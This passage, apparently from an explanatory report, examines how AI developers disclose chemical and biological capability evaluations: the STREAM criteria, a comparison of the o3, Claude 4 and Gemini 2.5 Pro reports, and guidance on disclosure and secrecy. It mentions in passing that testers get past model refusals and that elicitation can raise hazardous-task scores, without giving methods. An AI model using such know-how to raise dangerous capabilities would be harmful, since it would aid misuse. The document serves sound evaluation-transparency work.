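Each criterion in *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. The information must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert score that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats a report as insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it satisfies every criterion that applies.

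*STREAM (ChemBio)* awards points for the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. For example, a developer can get full credit on the criterion about checking an AI grader by explaining why nobody checked it. A report could therefore get a perfect score while describing a badly designed test, and a careful evaluation could score poorly because the developer wrote only a paragraph about it. The paper therefore warns against using the points to judge whether a model is safe.

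Several requirements apply only when there is something to disclose, such as a problem during the human baseline. If the developer doesn't mention the problem, outsiders will seldom notice the omission, and the report will probably lose no points for it.

Good reporting can show that two results differ because the evaluators used different settings, but, as NTI points out, it can't establish that two tests measure the same ability. For that, researchers would have to compare the tests directly, for example by checking whether models that do well on one also do well on the other.

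### Three model reports compared with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the criteria.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Disclosed | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, 8 of 22 for long-form questions | Its change of ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open answers; human scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT |
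| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Cut-offs for individual tests; human scores on VCT | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT; an example from its private test on biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT | Human scores |

All three developers reported a version of VCT, but each left out something that at least one of the others included. Reed and colleagues took the best reporting of each item from any of the three and found that it at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. Each developer could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by including what the others already report.

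Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, which gave a very different impression. Gemini outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, the comparison on VCT is unfair to the experts, who had to select every correct statement while Gemini had to choose only one option. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch but couldn't correct it without new test results.

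In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on VCT in the easier format, which has one correct option. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only the o3 report might have thought that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. OpenAI did name the format it had used, but it could hardly have explained the difference, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions, which may account for part of the change in results.

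Anthropic's private test on biological weapons had 33 questions about steps in making a weapon. Without an example question, readers can't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan. OpenAI had shown in its 2024 study of GPT-4 that a developer could publish such an example with the dangerous parts removed.

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. No developer gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete description of what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closest on the last of these by publishing a cut-off for each test, but it did not explain how it would combine the results. This omission matters when results conflict, as they did for Claude Opus 4.

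The comparison draws on limited evidence. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. All three researchers had also helped write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the counts show what readers lacked in spring 2025, not that developers had ignored an agreed standard. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently before all three discussed it, and the companies had a chance to object. The researchers have the impression that reports have become more detailed, and they recommend repeating the exercise on newer ones.

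#### A wider check in 2026

The same gaps exist outside biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold about half the time.

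The 96.5% figure may make the problem look worse than it is. A result counts as incomplete if a single setting is missing, and the tool relies on databases of results, so it may miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a model report. The disagreements between organisations are harder to dismiss, and nobody can find out what caused them without the settings.

The tool also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, one model's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced questions in one 500-question version. Tracing scores this way would also help with the different versions of WMDP. Each card has one view for researchers and another for policymakers, with warnings about missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only the developer has reported, and scores that aren't comparable. However, the cards can only organise information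 that is already published.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, including the information hazards and leaked questions described earlier. A description of how testers got past a model's refusals could help others do the same. Publicity about a danger could also give someone the idea of exploiting it, which is known as an "attention hazard". Methods of improving a model's performance may also be commercially valuable.

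The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information by who should see it.

| Who should see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, field of biology, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Complete threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, and how the evaluators enhanced the model |
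| Only those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model, details of training data, and private datasets |

The public tier covers much of what was missing in spring 2025. It includes models' accuracy, human scores and one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. The industry's guidelines therefore give no general reason to withhold this information.

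Most of what a reader would need to interpret the 62% would not help an attacker either. The number of questions, the treatment of refusals, the grader's error rate and the undergraduates' average contain no biology. Anthropic could also have given the highest possible score in its planning trial without helping an attacker. Because that detail was missing, Ho and Berg were left puzzled by a cut-off of 125%.

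Elicitation is harder to report safely. If a report revealed that a particular tool doubled a model's score on a hazardous task, readers could judge the result better, but an attacker would know which tool to add. Many of the experts that the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted these details to be public, but there was no consensus. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers could publish general principles, such as whether the model had tools, and the number of hours they spent on elicitation. Readers could then at least tell whether a developer had spent an afternoon or two months on it.

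*STREAM (ChemBio)* also allows a developer to omit sensitive details from a model report if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. Readers still can't check the details themselves, but they don't have to rely only on a company that wants to sell the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates the risk of such reliance with examples from other industries, including the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

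#### When secrecy depends on the result

Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines, the right tier for many items depends on the evaluation's result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability. Outsiders need the details to check that claim, and if it is true, there is less to hide. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

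Withholding test details when a model crosses the threshold is sensible for each report alone, but it could distort the public record. Suppose ten models take the same test, and seven stay below the threshold while three cross it. If developers publish details only for the seven, outside researchers could study the test mainly through models that failed it. They would find it hard to tell whether the three high scores reflected real ability or a fault in the test. Publishing the non-hazardous details in every case, such as the number of questions and the human baseline, would avoid much of this problem.

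Secrecy can also be temporary. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

### Guidance since STREAM

STREAM applies to the report a developer writes after an evaluation, when nobody may remember which settings the evaluators tried and rejected. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses the earlier stage, when evaluators are still trying settings. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

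Evaluators should record each change they make to a prompt or setting, why they made it and what effect it had. They should also record which company's servers ran the model. Two providers can offer the same model with different input length limits, or with its weights stored less precisely to save money, and these differences can affect its performance.

The guidance also warns against tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. If evaluators rewrite a prompt until the model gets particular questions right, its score on them may overestimate how it would do on others. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the other 20–30% for the final score. This is difficult with small biology tests. Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons would leave about eight for the final score, each worth more than 12 percentage points.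 The network leaves agentic evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results to other guidance.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED) for evaluators of all kinds, recommends confidence intervals for almost every result, since a model that gets 87 of 100 questions right may be no better than one that gets 83. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer. When a dataset is too dangerous to publish, it suggests describing how experts built and checked it, perhaps with made-up examples. It favours report templates but warns that rigid ones could encourage companies to game them.

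SecureBio has gone further on independence. It follows AEF-1, a standard it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and some rules of its own. In its public reports, it discloses which versions of the model it could test, for how long, and whether the developer paid. It also says when its access was too limited to assess something properly. It accepts no payment that depends on the results.

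Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. When it removes anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, so readers can tell a harmless gap from one that might change their minds. These rules bind only SecureBio, though, and it still depends on developers to let it test their models before release.

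Developers that follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have to meet a broader requirement. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

- internal validity, meaning that the result reflects what the evaluators set out to measure and not a fault in the test
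- external validity, meaning that it also holds under real-world conditions
- reproducibility, meaning that someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result

The 62% figure alone doesn't show that the result is internally valid, externally valid or reproducible. A lenient grader would undermine its internal validity, an unrealistic set of questions would undermine its external validity, and unreported settings would make it impossible to reproduce. But a developer can meet the requirement by demonstrating these qualities to a regulator without publishing the evidence, so other readers may still be unable to interpret the result.

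NTI's working group plans a shared reporting template for biological evaluations. It would have fields for the system, procedure and results, as well as the evaluators' assumptions and the decision the result is meant to inform. A developer that tested a model only to compare it with its predecessor would have to say so, which would make it harder for others to cite the score as proof of safety.

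The group also plans an exercise in which members receive the same finding and decide what they would do about safeguards and release. If they disagree, the organisers will try to work out whether the members read the evidence differently, assumed different threats, or applied different thresholds. A better report could settle only the disagreements about the evidence.
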